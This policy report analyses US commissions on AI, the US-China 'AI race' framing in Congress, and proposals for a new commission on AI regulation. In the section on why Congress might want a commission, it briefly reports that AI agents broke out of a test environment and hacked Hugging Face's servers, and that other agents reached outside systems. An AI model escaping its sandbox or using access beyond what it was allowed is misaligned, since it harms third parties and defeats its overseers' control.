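
The commission did qualify this language. Schmidt and Work wanted countries to "race together with partners" on discoveries such as vaccines, and the NSCAI wrote in its executive summary that the AI race was "not like the space race." It also covered safety and rights. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) already had a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems and another on privacy and civil liberties.

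The table sets the NSCAI's language beside the USCC's reports of 2024 to 2026.

| Theme | NSCAI | USCC |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | "We must win the AI competition" | A program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI |
| Values | "The AI competition is also a values competition" | Not a theme of its main AI recommendations |
| Readiness | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025 | A national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 |
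| Safety | Better testing, so that officials can trust AI enough to use it | Security assessments of Chinese models, but no safety rules for the AGI program |
| Rights | Audits, disclosure and redress for government AI | Consent before data brokers sell personal data |

Both commissions treated safety and rights mostly as part of the competition with China. The NSCAI contrasted American values with Chinese surveillance, and the USCC proposed its privacy rules partly to keep data from China. A legislator who read only these reports would find more reasons to protect Americans from Chinese AI than from American AI.

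The letter from Schmidt and Work doesn't mention the workers whom AI might replace or the electricity that data centers would need. The Future of Life Institute (2020), commenting with two other groups, urged the NSCAI to make pandemics and other nontraditional threats part of its main work instead of leaving them to a separate series of papers. After the final report came out, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman listed six premises that she thought the commission had never examined (Hendrix, *AI and National Security*, 2021).

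The USCC's 2025 advice did cover displaced workers, but its call for an AGI program left out loss of control. The NSCAI's chapter on testing had at least touched on that problem, on a smaller scale.

### What researchers have measured

Race language was common before the NSCAI published its final report. CSET's *Mainframes*, a 2020 study from a Georgetown University research center, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number describing AI as a competition grew, partly because writers were covering AI more, but their share of all articles about AI shrank. In a follow-up, CSET compared competition with three other popular frames: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Both studies covered public discussion in general, so Congress may have followed a different pattern.

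*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports more than tripled from the 2017–2018 Congress to the next one, when the NSCAI did most of its work. Members of that later Congress wrote 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with AI or mentioned it. The timing is consistent with the commission having had an influence, but the count measures attention, so a bill about beating China counts the same as one about biased hiring software. Congress also had many other sources of information, including the 243 reports discussing AI that the Congressional Research Service published during those two years.

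Leach looked more closely at what people said. The study covers six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements of about three lines each into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
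- American companies are building technology that serves the nation's values and interests, a belief Leach calls "AI nationalism."

Senator Chris Coons said that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. He asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy." This is close to the "values competition" that Schmidt and Work had described two years earlier. Leach attributes such language to the industry, and Leach's study wasn't designed to test whether senators had learned it from a commission.

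The two sources are hard to separate. Microsoft's president testified at one of the hearings, and a Microsoft executive had sat on the NSCAI. If a senator repeated an argument that both sources had made, a researcher couldn't tell from the transcript which one had persuaded the senator. Leach also illustrates the themes with quotations but doesn't report how often each theme occurred, so the study can't show whether talk of an AI race was becoming more common.

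Reviews of the wider debate support part of Leach's account. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* concludes from academic and policy literature that the framing comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* summarizes a 2025 article by Stefka Schmid and three colleagues, who found that governments mix security and economic aims with a desire for status and rarely use existing opportunities to cooperate.

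None of these studies was designed to measure a commission's effect on Congress. Such a study would code hearings from before and after each major report, and compare legislators who worked with the commission with similar colleagues who didn't. Without that comparison, the case that commissions influenced the language Congress uses depends on citations of their reports and the careers of people who worked on them.

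### Citations in Congress

Congress has cited the NSCAI by name in law at least twice, in section 247 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA and in the fiscal 2023 act's provision on responsible AI. These citations are strong signs of respect, but they concern how agencies manage AI and are not evidence that the commission led Congress to see AI as a race. Senator Cotton has also cited the USCC's *Two Loops* in a footnote.

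The House joint report on Chinese AI models is a useful test because it came out two days after the USCC's 2026 annual report covered the same subject. In the joint report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used the race framing themselves, writing that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap."

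But the chairmen's foreword names neither commission. They credited a different set of sources:

- documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor
- classified briefings and closed-door roundtables
- conversations with AI developers and cybersecurity executives
- public research, including a September 2026 advisory from three federal security agencies

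Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, likewise traced the findings to hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories.

The chairmen's main historical comparison came from Congress. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen feared that Chinese AI models would spread in the same way and be harder to remove, because anyone can copy, modify and rename them.

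The committees had also started long before the USCC made its 2026 recommendations. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) dates the investigation's opening to April 29. The chairmen were worried about American companies adopting cheap Chinese models and about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, the White House had accused China of distillation on an industrial scale a week earlier. That accusation is a more likely trigger than anything the USCC had published. The committees and the commission both wanted users to know which models they were running, but each would have reached that idea independently as Chinese models spread through American companies.

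### Where commissioners and staff went

The evidence on careers is stronger for the executive branch than for Congress. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits the NSCAI with lasting influence on personnel as well as policy. Its main example is Jason Matheny, an NSCAI commissioner who joined the Biden White House in 2021. *Wired* linked his work, and that of several others, to the October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. The NSCAI had recommended tighter limits on chipmaking equipment.

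But Matheny had also founded the Georgetown center CSET, and *Wired* traced the export controls to people who had overlapped there or at the White House science office. They could have come from that network even if the NSCAI had never existed.

Other prominent alumni also took jobs outside Congress. Ylli Bajraktari, who led the NSCAI's staff, then ran Schmidt's successor project, and Helberg of the USCC joined the State Department. They can still reach legislators through testimony and meetings, but they don't run committee hearings or write the questions.

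Several USCC commissioners are former congressional aides, so much of the movement there has been from Congress to the commission. They may have brought Congress's view of China with them, which would explain why USCC reports sound like congressional speeches even if the reports didn't influence the speakers. A complete record of where each commission's staff worked before and afterwards would be better evidence than a few well-known names.

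### Whether the race is real

A commission that said China and the United States were racing was doing its job if the race is real. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for technology policy, told Roll Call that leadership in AI was essential to the country's interests. He argued that exporting American systems would also spread American ideas about privacy and government. Williams (2025) describes President Xi Jinping as mobilizing the Communist Party and the whole country to outpace the United States in AI. Mahmood (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" whose "ambitions outstrip its abilities," an account in which there is a contest and the United States is winning it.

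The best-known critic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes the existing race to AGI as mostly between American companies.

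Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author was writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives the evidence in more detail. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would probably require. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but one of them, Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

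This evidence has limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing makes policy in private, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and rules. A government that wanted to hide an AGI program would leave it out of a five-year plan. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has paid for some of the policy groups it describes, though the article is critical of their influence.

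Much of the dispute comes from conflating economic and military competition with a race to AGI. The evidence for competition is strong, and Chinese developers have come close to American ones in some fields. The House chairmen reported that a Zhipu model anyone can download could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI is much weaker. The NSCAI wrote mainly about competition, so criticism of the race framing applies more to the USCC's 2024 call for an AGI project.

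Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that the story could become true by persuading Chinese leaders to start racing. There is little direct evidence of this so far. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance." A Chinese participant there said the plan made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one remark about a presidential plan, but a commission's call for a national race to AGI could plausibly have the same effect.

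### Other sources of the race framing

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before the commissions' main AI reports, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing to China began that year. Washington's broader view of China was also changing. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that the first Trump administration's 2017 national security strategy and 2018 defense strategy had restored great-power competition to American policy. Congress was already acting on this view when it created the NSCAI in August 2018.

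Technology companies also invoked competition with China early. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed government money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the USCC called for an American AGI project, which it also compared to the Manhattan Project.

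The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, said it had identified technology companies and the defense establishment as the loudest promoters of the "arms race" in 2019. Most of the NSCAI's best-known members came from those two groups, and some had business interests in the outcome. Lobbying and the commission were therefore not fully separate causes. The commission may still have contributed by giving an existing industry argument the authority of a bipartisan public body.

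The best timing evidence that the NSCAI influenced how Congress frames AI comes from 2021 and 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that in those years, a general concern about people misusing advanced AI turned into a concern about China. The shift came just after the NSCAI's final report and mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started it. But new officials with similar ideas were also taking office, and the export controls came from the administration.

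ChatGPT's release then made senior Biden officials more worried about AGI, Transformer reports. DeepSeek's January 2025 model alarmed investors and legislators, and Congress did not need a commission to see that a Chinese company had caught up. House members held a hearing on the company, at which one said it was "very clear now" that America had a real competitor, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The Select Committee also published an investigation of DeepSeek, CyberScoop reported.

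Lobbyists cited the AI race with China to argue against regulation. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead." In its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist who used the race to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws.

By 2026, politicians were using the race framing to argue for so many different policies that it no longer implied any particular one. Roll Call found Republicans using it to support more coal, faster permits and weaker environmental rules for mineral refineries. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to attack the administration for letting China buy chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepted that the competition was real but said people used it to "unlock" measures that Congress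 should judge on their own merits. The NSCAI had used the race mainly to argue for public spending, but its largest spending proposals failed even as its language spread.

### Jobs, power bills and catastrophic risk

Congress has also taken up subjects that neither commission emphasized. At the Senate hearings Leach studied, Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world," and Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. After ChatGPT made Congress pay attention to researchers and company executives, they raised the risks of extinction and loss of control, which no commission had put on the agenda.

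A June 2025 hearing on the AI race with China also covered other dangers. The House Select Committee on the CCP subtitled the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), "Why U.S. AI Must Lead," and Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that members of both parties insisted America had to stay ahead of China. But one witness, Beall (2025), told them the country was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and political advantage. *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Beall called the second "humanity against time," because any country that built superintelligence might lose control of it. Members and witnesses also discussed mass unemployment.

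In April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on the potential of AI, but members ended up describing their fears, some of them existential. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that they worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornographic images of real people, and military AI that might refuse to take lethal action. Only some of these fears resemble the NSCAI's, and members didn't need a shared document to start discussing them.

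Legislators were also moving away from framing AI as a race because of voters' concerns. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80 percent of respondents said they were concerned about AI, and 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. Many people blamed data centers for rising energy prices. The race had support too. In a RAND survey in the spring of 2025, 37 percent of respondents considered American leadership in AI critical, though the percentages can't be compared directly because the questions were different.

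Dan Cassino, a political scientist who runs a university poll, told Roll Call that talk of China might make data centers more acceptable to Republicans. He doubted that it would persuade voters in general, because they were already unwilling to accept higher energy prices for the sake of the war in Iran. People can see what they pay for electricity, but few can judge how close China is to the American frontier in AI. Legislators hear less from constituents about questions like China's progress, so a commission probably has more influence on how Congress sees them.

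## Proposals for a new commission on AI regulation

The NSCAI and the USCC approached AI mainly as a contest with China. Since 2023, legislators have also proposed commissions on AI regulation, AI's effects on jobs, and AI education. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, and their leaders were talking mostly about passing AI bills directly or setting up a new congressional committee.

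### The National AI Commission Act

On June 20, 2023, less than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representatives Ted Lieu (D), Ken Buck (R) and Anna Eshoo (D) introduced a bill to create a commission on AI regulation. Senator Brian Schatz (D) planned to introduce a Senate version. Lieu said in his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), that legislators had to "be humble" about how much they didn't know about AI.

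The *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would create a commission of 20 members, ten from each party. The four party leaders in Congress would appoint three members each. The President would appoint the other eight, choosing four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders. Every member would need a background in at least one of four areas: computer science or AI, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government. No area could supply a majority of the members.

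Congress had told the NSCAI to find ways to advance AI, whereas Lieu's commission would have had to ensure that the United States limited AI's risks "through regulation" while protecting American leadership in the field. Its members would therefore have assumed that the country needed some regulation. They would have reviewed how federal agencies divide oversight of AI, considered whether the government needed a new body for it, and designed a binding, risk-based framework.

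A risk-based framework sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The commission would have sorted applications into those with unacceptable risks, high or limited risks, and minimal risks, similar to the categories the European Union was then writing into its AI Act. A government using such categories might ban a system that scores citizens on their behavior, require testing of one that screens job applicants, and leave a spam filter unregulated. General-purpose models are harder to sort because the same model can write a poem or help with a cyberattack. For these models, the bill called for a separate assessment of whether a dedicated oversight structure for powerful general-purpose systems was feasible.

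The commission would have written three reports:

1. An interim report, due six months after the last member's appointment, with proposals for any urgent action.
2. A final report six months later, with the full framework.
3. A follow-up report a year after that, for adjustments. The commission would close within 30 days of submitting it.

The commission would have had little power over companies because it could not have issued subpoenas. Agencies would have had to answer its requests for information, but if someone refused to testify or hand over documents, it could only have notified congressional committees and investigators. That is a serious weakness, since the companies that build the strongest models hold most of the evidence about them. The bill also provided no money.

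Lieu promised that the commission would show the public its reasoning, yet the bill didn't require it to hold open hearings or even publish its reports. The bill placed the commission in the legislative branch, where FOIA and FACA generally don't apply, so a lawsuit like the one that opened the NSCAI's meetings would probably have failed.

The House referred the bill to its Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no later action. It stalled despite bipartisan support from 11 sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans. The bill expired in January 2025, and nobody seems to have reintroduced it in the next Congress. By then Buck and Eshoo had left the House, and Lieu had spent much of the previous year co-chairing a House task force on AI.

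### Bills on work and education

The most detailed commission bill of 2026 concerns the economy. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* on March 11. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in April, according to Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte's bill*.

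The Senate bill provides for ten voting members and four nonvoting officials from the Education, Labor, Commerce and Treasury departments. Each of the four party leaders in Congress must appoint one legislator from a relevant committee, and the other six voting members must be outside experts on AI, education, retraining or taxes. The sponsors evidently wanted legislators who could carry the recommendations back to their committees, as those on the Solarium commission did.

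The commission is meant to develop "consensus" recommendations, but the appointment rules don't guarantee consensus. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would appoint three members each, and the minority leaders two each. If one party controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January 2027, its appointees would outnumber the others six to four. The same split let one party's appointees adopt the financial crisis commission's report alone.

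Within seven months of enactment, the commission would have to estimate how AI will change employment after five and ten years in each of roughly 1,000 narrowly defined industries. It would also estimate federal revenue over the same periods. The final report, due after 13 months, would recommend laws on education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. The job estimates seem far too ambitious for a new staff, though the bill requires the commission to state its level of confidence in them.

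The bill is stronger than Lieu's in other ways. The commission could issue subpoenas and would start with $5.25 million. Four departments would have to send Congress their assessments of the final report within 60 days. However, the bill covers AI's economic effects but not the danger of losing control of advanced systems. The House version went to five committees, according to LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). Both versions will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

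Bill Sponsor's *AI for ALL Act* (2025) describes an AI Literacy and Education Commission. Its members, including officials from several departments, would write a national strategy and distribute teaching materials to the public in several languages. The commission would be closer to an education program than to a panel advising Congress on regulation.

### Baird's proposal of October 2026

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, revived the idea of a commission on regulation. She argued that AI developers' own warnings should end the debate about whether government needs to act. Congress still had to decide what to do, and she thought it was unprepared.

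Her commission would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would have six months to produce a first report on four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities must it build?
- What should developers and the organizations that deploy AI be responsible for, and how should government enforce those duties?
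- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

The first question addresses a gap, because the Commerce Department's AI center can evaluate models but is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards and doesn't regulate anyone.

Baird offers the Aspin-Brown and 9/11 commissions as precedents, although Aspin-Brown had only a modest effect on who controlled intelligence. Her best example of speed is a task force on information sharing convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she then ran. It produced a blueprint within six months, and agencies began carrying out its advice before the 9/11 Commission reported. But the task force was private, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a law or for party leaders to choose members.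 If speed matters most, the example is a reason to start with a private group and have a commission take over its work.

| | National AI Commission Act | Economy of the Future Commission Act | Baird's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2023 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Subject | Regulating AI | Jobs, education, taxes and industry | Government's role in managing AI risk |
| Members | 20, ten from each party | Ten voting, four nonvoting | Number not specified |
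| Sitting legislators | Not required | Four | Yes |
| First report | Six months after the last appointment | Seven months after enactment | Six months |
| Final report | Six months after the first | 13 months after enactment | Not specified |
| Subpoena power | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Bar on conflicts of interest | No | Yes | Not specified |

### Why Congress might want a commission

The best argument for a commission in 2027 is that a law would need Republican votes. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) to Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen, then rivals for majority leader, put the Democrats' possible total at 56 seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even then the party would need four Republicans, and the bill would still need President Trump's signature. Van Hollen favored changing how the filibuster works, but Schumer defeated him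 (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). A plan written with the help of respected Republicans would have a better chance than one from Democrats alone.

A regulatory framework would probably involve at least as many committees as the economy bill, and a commission could work out one plan before the committees divide it up.

The timing may also be better for a new commission, because no crisis had prompted the NSCAI. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its agents had also reached outside systems. These incidents gave legislators in both parties a reason to want action, though they aren't comparable to the September 11 attacks.

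### Delay, industry influence and duplicated work

A commission could give Congress an excuse to wait while AI systems become more capable. Lieu and his cosponsors anticipated this, so Section 2 of their bill states that Congress remains free to pass AI laws before the commission's reports come out. The bill also required the interim report to cover urgent measures. Baird likewise wants Congress to immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies.

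Section 2 wouldn't have forced anyone to act, though, and some of the bill's supporters talked about studying AI first. Buck wanted Congress to consider expert opinion "before the government takes action." The head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised legislators for trying to understand AI "before considering how it might be regulated." Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists also supported the bill, but he wanted Congress to act urgently on AI governance while the commission planned for the next decade.

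A commission's delay matters only relative to what Congress would have done without one. If Congress had attached Lieu's bill to the defense act that President Biden signed on December 22, 2023, the commission's final report would have been due in early February 2025. Even without a commission to wait for, Congress hadn't passed a framework by late 2026. But the final report would have come 17 months before the Hugging Face hack, and the follow-up five months before it, so neither could have addressed the attack. A commission that closes after two years can't keep rules current, so its most useful recommendation might be to create a permanent regulator.

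The second objection concerns who would sit on the commission. Lieu's bill barred a majority from any one background, but technology executives could still have held ten of the 20 seats. It had no rule on conflicts of interest, which critics of the NSCAI would have noticed. Baird would also give AI developers seats. A commission needs developers' knowledge, but it could get that from testimony without letting them vote on the rules for their own products.

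Warner and Rounds's bill goes further, forbidding congressional leaders to appoint anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Depending on how strictly the leaders read this rule, it might exclude very few people, or it might exclude even an economist whose retirement fund holds Microsoft shares. The commission would be exempt from FOIA and FACA, so the public would have trouble checking how the leaders applied the rule.

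Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Warner-Rounds bill, according to *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The safety advocates at the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation also endorsed it, so the companies' support doesn't show that they expected to control the commission. The companies may simply have preferred a study of jobs and taxes to immediate rules.

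A skeptic could also say that Congress has studied AI enough. The House task force that Lieu and Obernolte led had 24 members from 20 committees and made 89 recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*. The two later combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals based on its report into one bill. In 2024, a Senate AI Working Group wrote a roadmap that left the legislation to committees. House Democrats have since formed a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a party group rather than a chartered commission. Lieu told the Miami Herald that it would give the Democratic leader a framework by the end of 2026.

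Supporters can reply that none of this produced a binding plan that both parties accept. The Lieu-Obernolte package relies partly on voluntary standards, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, and the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy speaks for only one party. But on that account, the problem is disagreement more than ignorance. When Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a framework in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, the Democratic group rejected it the same day in its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). House Republican leaders didn't fully support the draft either. More expertise wouldn't settle whether states should be able to enforce their own laws. A bipartisan commission might broker a compromise, or its members might split the way Congress has.

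### A select committee, a caucus or immediate legislation

Several senators want a Senate committee to do the work. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to establish a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. He called for it to have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján backed the idea the same month. Hickenlooper suggested it again after the election, as a complement to the existing committees.

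Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that he also wanted a revived Office of Technology Assessment and immediate safety rules, including mandatory independent evaluations of AI companies. These proposals would have combined quick legislation with longer study, much as Baird suggests.

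Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the caucus will propose bills and, after serious incidents, quickly bring together developers, officials and independent experts. A caucus can start at once because members only have to agree to join, but it has no formal power.

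| Form | How to create it | Members | Power to compel testimony | Power to advance bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered commission | A law | Mostly outside experts | Only if the law grants it | No |
| Senate select committee | A Senate resolution | Senators | Yes, in Gallego's plan | Only if the Senate grants it |
| Joint committee | Agreement of both chambers | Members of both chambers | If the chambers grant it | Usually no |
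| Caucus | Members sign up | Legislators | No | No |
| Existing committees | No new step | Legislators | Yes | Yes |

The main advantage of a select committee over a commission is that the Senate could create it without the House or the President. It could also question companies under oath within months. But its members would also have to attend to other committees, campaigns and party leaders. Congress's inquiry into the September 11 attacks achieved less than the outside commission did. Existing committee chairs might also resist a rival committee.

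Schumer plans to legislate through the existing committees. His spokesperson told Newsweek that he had been working with incoming chairs for months on comprehensive AI legislation so that Democrats could start in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a July 2026 House bill that would have the federal government oversee how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders in September for a vote on their own bill.

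This is the fastest route if Congress has the votes. Otherwise, after a year of failed bills, Congress would be no further along than when it could have started a commission. Schatz and Warner, who backed the commission bills of 2023 and 2026, will be on Schumer's leadership team and could revive the idea then.

### From enactment to a statute

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. The table assumes that it creates a commission on April 1, which would be quick, since the NSCAI's bill took almost five months to become law. One column follows the deadlines in Lieu's bill, including 45 days for appointments and 60 for a first meeting. The other uses the time the NSCAI took to reach each step after President Trump signed the act creating it on August 13, 2018. The last two rows are estimates. They allow ten months for recommendations to become law, roughly as long as the Solarium's took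 in 2020, except that the date for the NSCAI's first measures is based on its own record.

| Step | Deadlines in Lieu's bill | NSCAI's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Commission becomes law | April 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 |
| First full meeting | May 31, 2027 | October 28, 2027 |
| Interim report | November 16, 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Final report | May 16, 2028 | October 2029 |
| First measures in law | September 2028 | August 2029 |
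| Full framework in law | March 2029 | August 2030 |

Even if everyone met every deadline, a full framework would take almost two years. The final report would reach Congress in the middle of a presidential election year. Any bill based on it would expire in January 2029, less than eight months later, if not enacted by then, and supporters would have to start again with a new Congress and a new President. The 9/11 Commission's main proposals passed in an election year, but there was far more public pressure to pass them.

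Baird hoped that a new Congress would be ready to act by spring 2027. A chartered commission can no longer realistically report by then. Even if Congress created one on December 31, 2026, and leaders took 45 days to name its members, a report six months later would arrive in mid-August 2027.

Appointments are the weakest point in Lieu's timetable. The six months for the interim report begin only when all 20 members have been appointed, and the President appoints eight of them. A President who opposed regulation could delay the commission by leaving one seat empty. Warner and Rounds avoided this by counting their deadlines from enactment, having Congress appoint every voting member, and letting the commission work with vacancies. A new bill could copy those rules. It could also ask for recommendations in batches, like the NSCAI's, so that Congress could act on some of them before the final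 report.
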